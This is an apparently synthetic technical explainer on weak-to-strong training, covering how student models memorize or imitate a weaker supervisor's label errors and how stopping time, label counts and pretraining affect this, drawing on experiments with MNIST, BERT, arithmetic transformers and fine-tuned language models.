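# Training Strong Models on Flawed Supervision: When Supervisor Errors Are Memorized and How to Limit It

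## The problem of learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model (the student) learns from labels provided by a less capable supervisor, which can be a person or a smaller model. A label is the answer that accompanies a training example. Some of the labels are wrong, so the student may learn the supervisor's mistakes as well as the task its developers intended. Whether it does depends partly on ordinary training choices, such as how long to train and how many labels to use.

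In a recent experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a language model with about half a billion parameters, to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion. Each training example contained a user's request and two candidate answers from a public dataset of chat preferences. The small model judged which answer was better, and the large model trained on those judgments. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. One answer gives the correct figure, about 70 °C, in a single line. The other gives 100 °C in three well-written paragraphs. If the small model prefers the long answer, the large model is trained to prefer it too, even though its earlier training may have taught it enough physics to choose the correct one.

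Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the same project, explains why a weak model is used to supervise a strong one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for future systems that exceed them. A person who cannot follow a million lines of generated code may still have to judge whether the code does what the user wanted. A model will then train on those judgments, some of which will be wrong.

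### What training does with a wrong label

The student in this example has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training that adjusts the model's parameters for a particular task. It adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. For a choice between two answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labeled answer. The loss is 0.11 if the student gives the supervisor's answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives that answer 10%.

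That calculation is the same whether or not the label is correct. If the label is wrong and the student gives 90% probability to the right answer, it incurs the larger loss, and the update moves it toward the wrong label.

An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Developers usually keep some examples out of training as a validation set and check the model on them during training. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on others, and the standard warning sign is a rising validation loss. That sign can fail when a flawed supervisor also labeled the validation set, because a student that learns the supervisor's systematic errors will do better on it. To detect the damage, the developer needs a small set of trusted labels, which someone has checked well enough to treat as correct.

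### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) set out the four-step experiment that later work has largely followed. They ran it on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles and the preference data used for ChatGPT.

1. Train the supervisor. The researchers split a dataset with correct labels in half and fine-tune a small model on the first half.
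2. Produce the weak labels. The small model labels the second half, which it has not seen. (On its own training examples it would make unrealistically few mistakes. For the same reason, in the language tasks, examples that share a question or passage stay in the same half.) A weak label is often a probability, such as 70% for the second answer.
3. Train the student. A larger pretrained model is the student, and the weak labels are all the supervision it gets.
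4. Train the strong ceiling. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, to show what the student could have reached with a perfect supervisor.

The researchers then measure the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on the same test set, against correct labels. Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

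If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, and the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling despite the weak labels. A student worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

A student with a higher PGR can be less accurate, as an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues shows. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student, built on a strong vision model, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. Another, built on a weaker vision model, reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If the gap is two points, a one-point error in the student's score shifts the PGR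 by 0.5.

There is also a more basic limit, which is that computing a PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score the test. Researchers have these labels because their experiments only simulate a lack of them. A developer whose task nobody can label reliably has no ceiling to compare against, and has to rely on methods that worked on tasks with known answers.

The experiment became well known because students often outperform their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained student may already have most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to bring it out. In current theory, as Li and Cai (2026) describe it in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Students still usually perform worse than they would if trained on correct labels. *Trust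 Functions* (2026) traces part of that gap to systematic mistakes that pass from supervisor to student.

The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it will be when people supervise stronger models. Language models train on huge amounts of human writing, so a future student could be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. Today's students have had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and add that pretraining text probably contains good human answers to many of the test tasks, which a student could draw on. Pretraining text would not contain such answers for tasks beyond human ability.

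### Random and systematic errors

A supervisor's accuracy measures how many of its labels are wrong, but not which ones. A random error is a wrong label that cannot be predicted from the input, as when an annotator who knows the better answer occasionally clicks the wrong button. A systematic error depends on features of the input, so it recurs on similar inputs. For example, an annotator who is impressed by length picks the longer answer even when the shorter one is better.

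Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors of both kinds. Starting from correct labels, they flipped those of randomly chosen examples in one version and those of the longest examples in another. Both versions had exactly as many errors as a real weak model, so all three supervisors had the same accuracy.

Random and systematic errors affect the student differently when it sees many similar examples. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of answer pairs at random, the majority label across eleven pairs that the student cannot tell apart will be right about 92% of the time. With 101 such pairs, a wrong majority is extremely rare. A student that fits the general tendency of its labels will average these errors out, and more labels help it do so. But if the supervisor always picks the longer answer, every label is wrong in a group of pairs where the shorter answer is better, and collecting more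 labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong rule.

Real supervisors' errors fall somewhere between random and systematic. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, its errors are not strictly random, because the input determines them. But many of these errors depend on the input in ways too complex for a student to infer from the labels it has, so they are effectively random to that student.

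### Memorization and imitation

Averaging works only while the student fits the overall pattern in its labels without fitting the exceptions. A large network can also fit the exceptions one at a time. Memorization here means fitting the wrong label of a particular training example. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some with deliberately false sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). By the end of training, the models gave the false sums for those problems but still added new numbers almost perfectly.

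Imitation means learning the supervisor's systematic errors as a rule and repeating them on new inputs. A student trained on thousands of judgments by the annotator who favors long answers may come to prefer long answers even to questions the annotator never saw. This can happen even if the student cannot reproduce any single label from its training set. Imitation is the more serious failure for most purposes, because people use trained models on new inputs.

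Whether a student imitates a supervisor's mistakes or memorizes them depends largely on whether it can find a pattern behind them. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRAP* with made-up job applications. The model had to produce a "portal number" for each applicant, computed from six details in the file by an unstated rule. The rules ranged from a small lookup table to complicated modular arithmetic. Models learned the easiest rule within a few epochs and, when training was stopped at the lowest validation loss, had memorized almost nothing about individual applicants. They never found the harder rules, so they could lower the loss only by tying each number to the name and ID beside it. The portal numbers were not mistakes, but the loss is calculated the same way for wrong labels, so a student can likewise only memorize mistakes that have no pattern it can learn.

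Memorization also depends heavily on repetition. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in the memorization literature. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, measured it during fine-tuning by planting random codes in the training data of a vision-language model. They hid each code in the input so that the model could not read it off. After training, they ranked the true code against 19,999 decoys by the probability the model gave each. A model that had learned nothing would rank the true code around 10,000th. The median code ranked about 1,160th after one appearance in training and about 20th after two. In a companion run, it ranked first after four appearances.

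Even a single exposure leaves a trace, so memorization tends to need repetition but has no sharp threshold. Similar examples also contribute. When the researchers added other records of the same kind, with different codes and many repeats, the median rank of codes that appeared once rose to about 157th. The exact counts will not carry over to weak labels, because a code is much longer than a one-word preference. When the researchers made the code visible in the training image and then hid it again for testing, the median rank was close to chance even after 128 appearances. The model had learned to copy the code from the screen, so training did little to make it memorize the code.

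A student can learn to imitate its supervisor's errors without seeing any example twice. If the supervisor prefers the longer answer in ten thousand different pairs, one pass shows the student that preference ten thousand times. Burns and colleagues warn that overfitting can happen within a single epoch, "without classic overfitting to any specific training examples", and in some runs they saw accuracy on correct labels begin to fall within the first epoch. They also note that a student that simply fits unlimited weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would reduce the PGR to zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports this pattern in language models trained on a smaller model's outputs. The student beat its teacher only while the teacher's data was limited. With enough data, the student's loss rose until it matched the teacher's.

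Memorized errors and systematic bias need different remedies. Removing duplicates and making fewer passes over the data should reduce memorization, but neither does much about a bias that runs through thousands of distinct examples. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor can make that bias worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows in a simple linear model that a student with too few weak labels lacks the signal to learn the task, but one with too many can inherit the teacher's noise.

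A developer has to choose settings that let the student learn the task without also learning the supervisor's mistakes. The main ones are when to stop training, how many labels to use, how large the student is, and how much regularization to apply (any constraint or added loss term that limits how closely a model fits its training labels). Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. None of these settings acts only on the wrong labels. Stopping early, for example, cuts short the learning of both right and wrong labels, so it can help only if the student tends to fit the right ones sooner or more easily.

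## Why networks often learn correct labels first, and when they do not

Ordinary neural networks can fit labels that contain no information. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard networks on data whose true labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new examples. The model, its size and the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) were the same as in training on the true labels. Regularization was neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

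A student that trains for long enough can therefore probably reproduce every mistake in its weak labels, but it may be more accurate earlier in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the training labels in two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). Accuracy on correctly labeled validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the random ones.

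In another experiment, a small network was trained for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With the real labels, it classified many images correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. With random labels, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. All examples should be about equally hard for a network that memorizes them one by one, so the easy images must be easy partly because they share patterns with other images.

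In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) call the first phase early learning. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, but later it switched to the wrong labels. They also proved that a simple linear classifier goes through the same two phases, so the pattern is not specific to deep networks.

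### Timing the two phases

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give exact timings for a small network on MNIST. They trained a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, with about 670,000 parameters on 60,000 images for 200 epochs. For a chosen share of the images, they replaced each label with a randomly drawn wrong digit. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

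| Wrong labels | Mislabeled images on which the network gave the true digit at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch by which the network had memorized 10% of the wrong labels | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% |
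| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and at epoch 5 the network had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epochs 18 to 23 the network had memorized half of the wrong labels. The period of good test accuracy and little memorization was therefore short, and it came earlier when more of the labels were wrong.

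With 60% of the labels wrong, memorization also cut this network's test accuracy by more than half by the end of training. The language models in *Reason to Rote*, by contrast, lost almost no accuracy from memorizing false sums. A likely reason is that a new handwritten digit resembles some of the mislabeled ones, so what the network stores about those images affects its answer, while an exception to a rule of arithmetic need not affect any other sum.

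Baygorrea and Gomes saw similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and with several other training settings. These results all come from one small architecture, two easy datasets and artificial errors, so we should not expect the epoch numbers to carry over to a language model.

### Why the majority wins at first

The usual explanation starts from the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes. With the standard classification loss, the label enters the gradient only through the difference p − y, where p is the probability the network gives to an answer, and y is 1 if that answer is the label and 0 otherwise. An example therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient if the network already predicts its label with confidence, but a lot if the label contradicts the network's prediction.

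Suppose 100 training examples share one feature, 80 have correct labels and 20 have wrong ones, and there are two possible answers. If the network has so far learned to use only the shared feature, it gives the correct answer the same probability p on all 100. Each correct label pushes p up with strength 1 − p, and each wrong label pushes it down with strength p. If p starts at 0.5, the upward push is 80 × 0.5 = 40 and the downward push is 20 × 0.5 = 10, so p rises until it reaches 0.8, where both pushes equal 16 (80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8). The network then gives the correct answer the higher probability on all 100 examples, including the 20 with wrong labels.

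But each example also has features of its own, such as an odd pen stroke, and no other label offsets the push on those. When p is 0.8, a wrong label pushes on its example's own features with strength 0.8 and a correct label with strength 0.2. The loss is 1.61 on each wrong label and 0.22 on each correct one, so further training mostly fits the wrong labels. Memorization comes later because, at the start of training, each example's own features received a push of 0.5 from that example alone, while the shared feature received a net push of 30.

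Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for two clusters of points in a high-dimensional space. Early in training, the classifier treats all points about equally, so the gradient follows the average labeled example. Because most labels are correct, this average stays close to the direction that separates the clusters. As the classifier learns that direction, the correctly labeled points contribute less to the gradient, which shifts to directions unrelated to the separation. When there are nearly as many dimensions as points, the classifier has enough of these directions to memorize every wrong label. The researchers used this analysis to design early-learning regularization, an added loss term that counteracts the gradients of the wrong labels.

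In the first epoch the case is simpler, because the network has not yet seen any example twice. As Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, point out, each update then uses fresh data, so training lowers the expected loss over all possible examples and cannot yet exploit the quirks of particular ones. Suppose the correct labels are +1 or −1 and a fraction γ of the labels are coin flips. The coin flips average to zero, so they pull predictions toward zero without favoring a wrong answer. With a squared loss, the best prediction shrinks from y to (1 − γ)y, which still has the right sign. (Xu and colleagues state a stronger theorem, in which the loss on correct labels falls toward zero as the data grows. That cannot hold in general, because a prediction of (1 − γ)y leaves a loss of γ²/2.)

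This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which often lasts only one or a few epochs, but it depends on the errors being random. Systematic errors do not average out, and they make the expected loss favor the wrong rule. In some runs, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy decline during the first epoch, which random errors alone would probably not cause.

#### Common labels and correct labels

The argument so far applies whether or not the most common label is correct, and the extreme conditions in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments show both cases. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the correct label was still the most common for each digit, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong label, and test accuracy reached 86%. When all the labels were wrong, images of each digit carried every label except the correct one, and test accuracy ended at 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Training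 on labels drawn without regard to the image gave 10.1%.

The researchers also tried a more systematic error, in which the wrong label was always the next digit, so that a 3 became a 4. With 40% of the labels changed in this way, the network reproduced the wrong label on 21% of the mislabeled images after one epoch. The researchers calculated that this figure would have been about 19% if the network's predictions had not depended on which images were mislabeled. Nearly all of the agreement therefore came from a general tendency to answer with the next digit, which the network learned before it memorized individual cases.

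Networks can also learn correct labels late. An unusual example has few similar ones to support its label, so a network has to fit it much as it fits a mislabeled one. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image networks for up to 4,000 epochs and found a separate later phase in which the networks fitted atypical images, even without added label errors. The phases were easier to tell apart in a vision transformer than in ResNet, an older convolutional design, and with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. In weak-to-strong training, a student stopped early may therefore miss rare cases that its supervisor labeled correctly.

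### How fast each pattern is learned

Most features appear in more than one example but not in all of them. A standard calculation covers these features, as well as those unique to one example or common to all. It is exact for linear models with squared loss and approximate for networks whose features change little during training.

Let f be the list of the model's predictions on all the training examples and y the list of their labels. If the training steps are very small, the predictions change according to

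df/dt = −K(f − y)

where K is a matrix with one entry for each pair of examples. The entry measures how far training on one example moves the prediction on the other. Such a matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which it simply multiplies by a number, λ. Each direction is a pattern of predictions across the whole training set, such as "higher on every image with a closed loop". Along any one direction the equation becomes df/dt = λ(y − f). If the prediction starts at zero, the solution is

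f(t) = y(1 − e^(−λt))

After time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the labels' component along that direction. The strength λ is large for a pattern that many similar examples support together and small for one that distinguishes an example from others very like it.

Suppose the correct labels amount to a signal of size 1 along a direction with λ = 1, and the supervisor adds an error of size 0.8 along a direction with λ = 0.05. The supervisor's squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. The student's squared error is the unlearned part of the signal, squared, plus the learned part of the error, squared:

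e^(−2t) + 0.64(1 − e^(−0.05t))²

At t = 3 the student has learned 95% of the signal and 14% of the error, and its squared error is about 0.015. At t = 60 it has learned the entire signal and 95% of the error, and its squared error is about 0.58, nearly as high as the supervisor's.

Now move the error to a direction that also has λ = 1.

| Training time | Squared error when the mistake has λ = 0.05 | Squared error when the mistake has λ = 1 |
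|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The student now learns signal and error at the same rate, so at every stopping time its predictions contain 0.8 units of error for each unit of signal. The squared error still has a minimum, about 0.39 just before t = 1, but only because the student has by then learned little more than half of each. The small gain from stopping early disappears if the task is to choose between two answers, because scaling the signal and the error down by the same factor doesn't change any of the choices.

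A supervisor's random errors lie mostly along weak directions, because no group of similar examples supports them. But a preference for long answers affects thousands of examples in the same way, and length is easy to detect, so the student may learn that preference as fast as the task, or faster. If the error has λ = 1 and the signal has λ = 0.05, the squared error at t = 3 is 1.32, which is worse than before training. By t = 60 it has fallen to 0.64. A student stopped early would therefore have learned most of the error but little of the task.

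The calculation treats K as fixed, but real networks learn new features as they train, which changes K. It helps predict which errors early stopping can remove, but not when to stop training.

### A task in which wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks can fit wrong labels before correct ones even when the wrong labels are random and in the minority. Their main task was modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, after replacing some of the answers with random wrong ones.

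In networks trained to add pairs of numbers, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened in small and large networks and with several optimizers, and the gap was widest when few labels were wrong. The networks soon fitted all their training labels, but typically became accurate on new pairs of numbers only much later, a delay known as grokking. Stopping training early would have left a network that reproduced some of the wrong labels and had not yet learned to add.

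Liu and Lu connect the reversal to full-batch training, in which every update uses the entire training set. They split the gradient into a part from the correct labels and a part from the wrong ones. At the start of training, the two parts partly opposed each other, but each update still lowered the loss on both groups, with a larger drop per example on the wrong labels. They attribute this to the wrong labels being few, so that each one receives a larger push. In ordinary training, each update uses a small batch, and different batches contain different wrong labels, so the pushes do not build up in the same way.

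Having few wrong labels and training on full batches cannot fully explain why a network sometimes learns the wrong labels first, because the proof by Liu and colleagues assumes both conditions and the network still learns the correct labels first. The benefit per example that a group of labels gets from its own gradient is the squared length of the group's total gradient divided by the number of examples in the group. If the examples' gradients point in unrelated directions, the squared length grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the size of the group cancels out. If the gradients reinforce one another, the larger group benefits more per example. When the two groups' gradients oppose each other, the harm per example is greater for the smaller group. The network can therefore learn the wrong labels first only if the correct labels reinforce one another less than random labels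 do.

Modular addition is unusual because knowing one of the input numbers gives no information about the answer, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains. When the first number is 5 and the second runs from 0 to 112, the correct answer takes each of the 113 possible values exactly once, so no two examples in the group have the same correct label. A network that starts from small weights makes its earliest progress where examples share both an input number and a label. Correctly labeled examples never share both, but randomly labeled ones sometimes do by chance.

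Wang and colleagues found that if 10% of the labels are random, a randomly labeled example has on average about two others that share its label and one of its numbers, while a correctly labeled example has about 0.2. In their experiments, the loss on the random labels fell faster than the loss on the correct labels during the first 100 epochs at almost every noise level they tried.

In modular addition, the assumption that correct labels share a feature the network can use early fails. The correct labels do form a pattern, but the network can use it only after learning to combine both inputs in the right way, which takes a long time. The same could happen in other tasks where no single part of the input hints at the answer.

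Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, which would be a more serious challenge because images of the same digit do share features. They trained a three-layer network with 5% of the labels wrong. After one full-batch update, its predictions matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. After the second update, they matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones.

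Chance can explain these numbers, so they do not show that the network had fitted any wrong labels. After its first update, the network was worse than guessing, giving the true digit on 2.86% of images and one of the nine other digits on the remaining 97.14%. A wrong label drawn at random from those nine would match one in nine of these wrong predictions, or 10.8% of the mislabeled images. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second update. Both figures are close to what Liu and Lu measured, and the calculation also fits their run with 20% wrong labels. Chance cannot explain the modular-addition result, because a random wrong label there would match a prediction less than 1% of the time.

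All the networks in these experiments started from random weights and had to learn their features during training, whereas a pretrained student already has many. If it can already add, the correct sums share a feature from the first update, which removes the reason for the reversal. But pretraining may also have made some of the supervisor's typical mistakes easy to learn, and the student could then learn those just as early.

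## Whether fine-tuned language models follow the same order

Unlike an image classifier trained from scratch, a fine-tuned language model starts with features from pretraining, trains on each example only a few times, receives smaller updates, and may learn from labels that are whole paragraphs.

The pretrained features probably matter most. In the linear calculation above, a student learns each pattern at a rate λ that depends on the student's features. Suppose pretraining raises the task's λ from 1 to 10 but leaves the λ of the supervisor's random errors at 0.05. Without pretraining, the student's squared error is below 0.1 from about t = 1.2 to t = 10. With pretraining, it falls below 0.1 at about t = 0.12 and stays there until t = 10. The period in which the student has learned the task but few of the errors is therefore much longer relative to the time it takes to learn the task. But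 pretraining can also raise the λ of a systematic error, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

Training for only a few epochs should delay memorization, but not the imitation of systematic errors. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small image network that began to memorize wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12, while developers often fine-tune language models for only one to three epochs.

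A small learning rate (the size of each update) delays the learning of right and wrong labels alike. In the linear calculation, training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the rate doubles the number of steps the student needs to reach the same point. A lower rate therefore reduces the number of errors the student learns only if the developer does not add steps to compensate.

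Training on long text outputs could make supervisor errors either less or more harmful. A worked solution with one arithmetic slip still gives the student mostly correct text to learn from, unlike a wrong yes-or-no label. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes a 2024 finding by Havrilla and Iyer that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in their training solutions but suffer from even a few errors that corrupt every later step. But a long label also contains more details that set its example apart, which probably makes the exact wording easier to memorize.

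### The plateau in BERT

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied this question in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to find the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They shuffled up to 50% of the training labels and measured performance with F1, a score that falls when the model misses names or marks words that are not names.

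When BERT was fine-tuned on data with some wrong labels, training went through three phases. During *fitting*, training and validation scores rose quickly. During *settling*, which lasted several epochs, neither score changed much, and BERT agreed with the wrong labels less often than a random classifier would. This phase was shorter when more labels were wrong, but whatever their share, BERT learned no new training examples in the third and fourth epochs. During *memorization*, the training score rose again as BERT fitted the wrong labels, and the validation score fell.

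With 30% of the labels shuffled, BERT's validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with correct labels. Unlike the image network, BERT stayed near its best performance for several epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered little.

Pretraining seems to have produced the plateau. When Tänzer and colleagues trained BERT's architecture from random weights, its fit to the wrong labels improved steadily. Two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same three phases as BERT. A pretrained image model instead began memorizing wrong labels on CIFAR-10 immediately. The researchers trained it with BERT's optimizer settings, which may not have suited it, so this result is weak evidence that the plateau depends on pretraining on text.

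A drawback of the plateau is that BERT also failed to learn correct labels that were rare. When the researchers removed most sentences containing place names, BERT needed about 25 examples of the category before it predicted any place names, and about 100 before its performance leveled off. On biomedical text, it needed almost 50 examples before it began to predict a category.

Later experiments found the same order in other settings. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), a model fine-tuned to sort questions by type, with 20% of the labels wrong, fitted the correct labels first and the wrong ones gradually afterward. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, accuracy on correctly labeled and mislabeled math problems rose equally at first, then diverged.

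### Correct sums beneath the false ones

*Reason to Rote* used addition problems to study how language models memorize false answers. Its main model was a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, trained from scratch on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of them with false answers. By step 4,000, the model correctly answered nearly all the problems with false answers in the training data, although it had never seen the correct ones. After step 5,000, or roughly 250 passes through the data, it began to switch to the false answers.

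The researchers also trained models on two-step questions, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with some answers replaced by random names. The order was the same, although accuracy on the mislabeled questions never reached 100% before memorization began.

The four-layer model still did the addition after memorizing wrong answers. The researchers decoded its intermediate results with its own output layer, a technique called the logit lens. One layer before the end, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. At the final layer, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one in almost all of them. In the two-step questions, memorized answers depended partly on the reasoning. When the researchers removed the model's internal representation of the person linking the two steps (Adam's mentor), the model became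 less likely to give the memorized name.

For addition, the model stored false answers by slightly adjusting neurons it already used for correct sums. For example, one neuron was normally active for certain ranges of sums. After memorization, its activity on the mislabeled problem 3536 + 4028 dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped produce the false answer 6108. The model could still add new numbers because such changes were specific to individual problems.

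The memorized answers also depended heavily on their first digit. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model usually completed the correct sum. In a longer output, a memorized error may depend on a few early words, and the student may give a correct answer if it begins differently.

A network can learn a correct rule despite much more noise than this. Liu and Lu, whose modular-addition networks fitted wrong labels first, also trained networks with 80% of the labels wrong. These networks did poorly on new problems, but their accuracy was nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the strongest periodic component of each neuron's weights, the part that carries out modular addition.

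The two arithmetic tasks probably differ in order because ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, offers partial clues. The leading digits of two numbers are enough to guess the first digit of their sum about half the time, so correct labels share a feature that the model can use early. The four-digit models also trained on batches of 2,048 examples rather than full batches.

Neither experiment involved pretraining, so they show what a transformer or a simple network can do, but not how soon a fine-tuned model will do it. The noise level in *Reason to Rote* was also low, at 2% to 10%.

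### Accuracy before memorization

If a model learns the general rule before it memorizes, its performance just before memorization should indicate how well it will do on new problems. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning the pretrained models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on math problems with worked solutions. All the solutions were correct, so memorization here meant reproducing a solution's wording.

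Each training problem's score is the highest share of correct answers the model reached before it began to copy the solution. If a model solves a problem in its own words in 80% of attempts during the second epoch and copies the solution from the third epoch onward, the problem scores 0.8. If the model always fails until it copies the solution, the problem scores 0, even though the model's final training accuracy on it is 100%.

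The average of these scores explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in accuracy on new problems across training runs, depending on the model and dataset, while final training accuracy predicted little. The runs differed in learning rate by a factor of 1,000, in length from one to six epochs, and in the amount of data. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried a range of cutoffs for what counts as copying and chose one separately for each model and dataset.

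In a second test, the model had to continue an answer that began with a neutral phrase such as "We know that". It usually still reached the right answer on problems it had solved in its own words, but its accuracy dropped sharply on problems whose solutions it had only copied.

These results suggest that memorizing the training set need not harm a fine-tuned model if it learns to solve the problems first. The learning rate affects how much the model learns before it memorizes. In runs with the same model and data but different learning rates, some models reached nearly perfect training accuracy but differed widely in how well they solved new problems.

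The measure is harder to use with a flawed supervisor because computing it requires correct answers. Scores based on weak labels would mislead in the same way as a weakly labeled validation set. Kang and colleagues recommend collecting more problems like those with low scores, which made training 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient in their experiments. But with weak labels, a low score may mean that the label is wrong, and this strategy could then add more wrong labels.

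### Larger losses from flipped sentiment labels

The more recent *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) seems to contradict the BERT result. The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Each model was trained for three epochs on 10,000 reviews with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels reversed. The table gives accuracy on correctly labeled test reviews. The last column treats the labels with 40% errors as coming from a supervisor with 60% accuracy.

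| Student | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | PGR at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 0.74 |

After fine-tuning with 40% of its labels flipped, Qwen2 was slightly less accurate than the labels and much less accurate than the 70% it scored before fine-tuning. With 30% flipped, where a direct comparison with BERT is possible, GPT-2 lost only 2.5 points and Llama-2 gained 1 point. The contrast with BERT therefore comes mainly from Qwen2 and from the runs with 40% of labels flipped.

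Overtraining probably doesn't explain the difference, since three epochs would have ended within BERT's settling phase. Qwen2 and Llama-2 were trained using small added matrices (low-rank adapters) instead of the full model, but this doesn't explain the difference either, because GPT-2 scored about the same with both methods.

One likely cause is that sentiment has only two labels, so all errors on similar examples support the same wrong answer. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%, so a fairly small error in the model's estimate can change its answer. In a task with nine labels and evenly spread errors, the correct answer would still have 60%, but each wrong one would have only 5%. Small groups of similar examples also become less reliable. The majority label across eleven such examples is right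 about 75% of the time when 40% of labels are flipped, compared with 92% when 30% are flipped.

The flipped examples also seem to have been chosen by influence, an estimate of how strongly each training example affects the model, rather than at random. In a side experiment on GPT-2 with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 82.3% with random flips and 75.5% with influential ones, and the second figure matches the main result. Choosing influential examples therefore accounts for about 7 of the 16 points that GPT-2 lost. Such flips depend on the input, as many mistakes by real annotators do, so the student may have learned part of the pattern.

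Chance also had a large effect. The random seed sets the starting values of the adapters and the order of the examples. Repeating the Llama-2 run at 40% with three other seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model either learned to reverse many answers or failed to produce a valid label, which also counted as an error. The Qwen2 figure of 57.7% comes from a single seed, so it could be unusually low.

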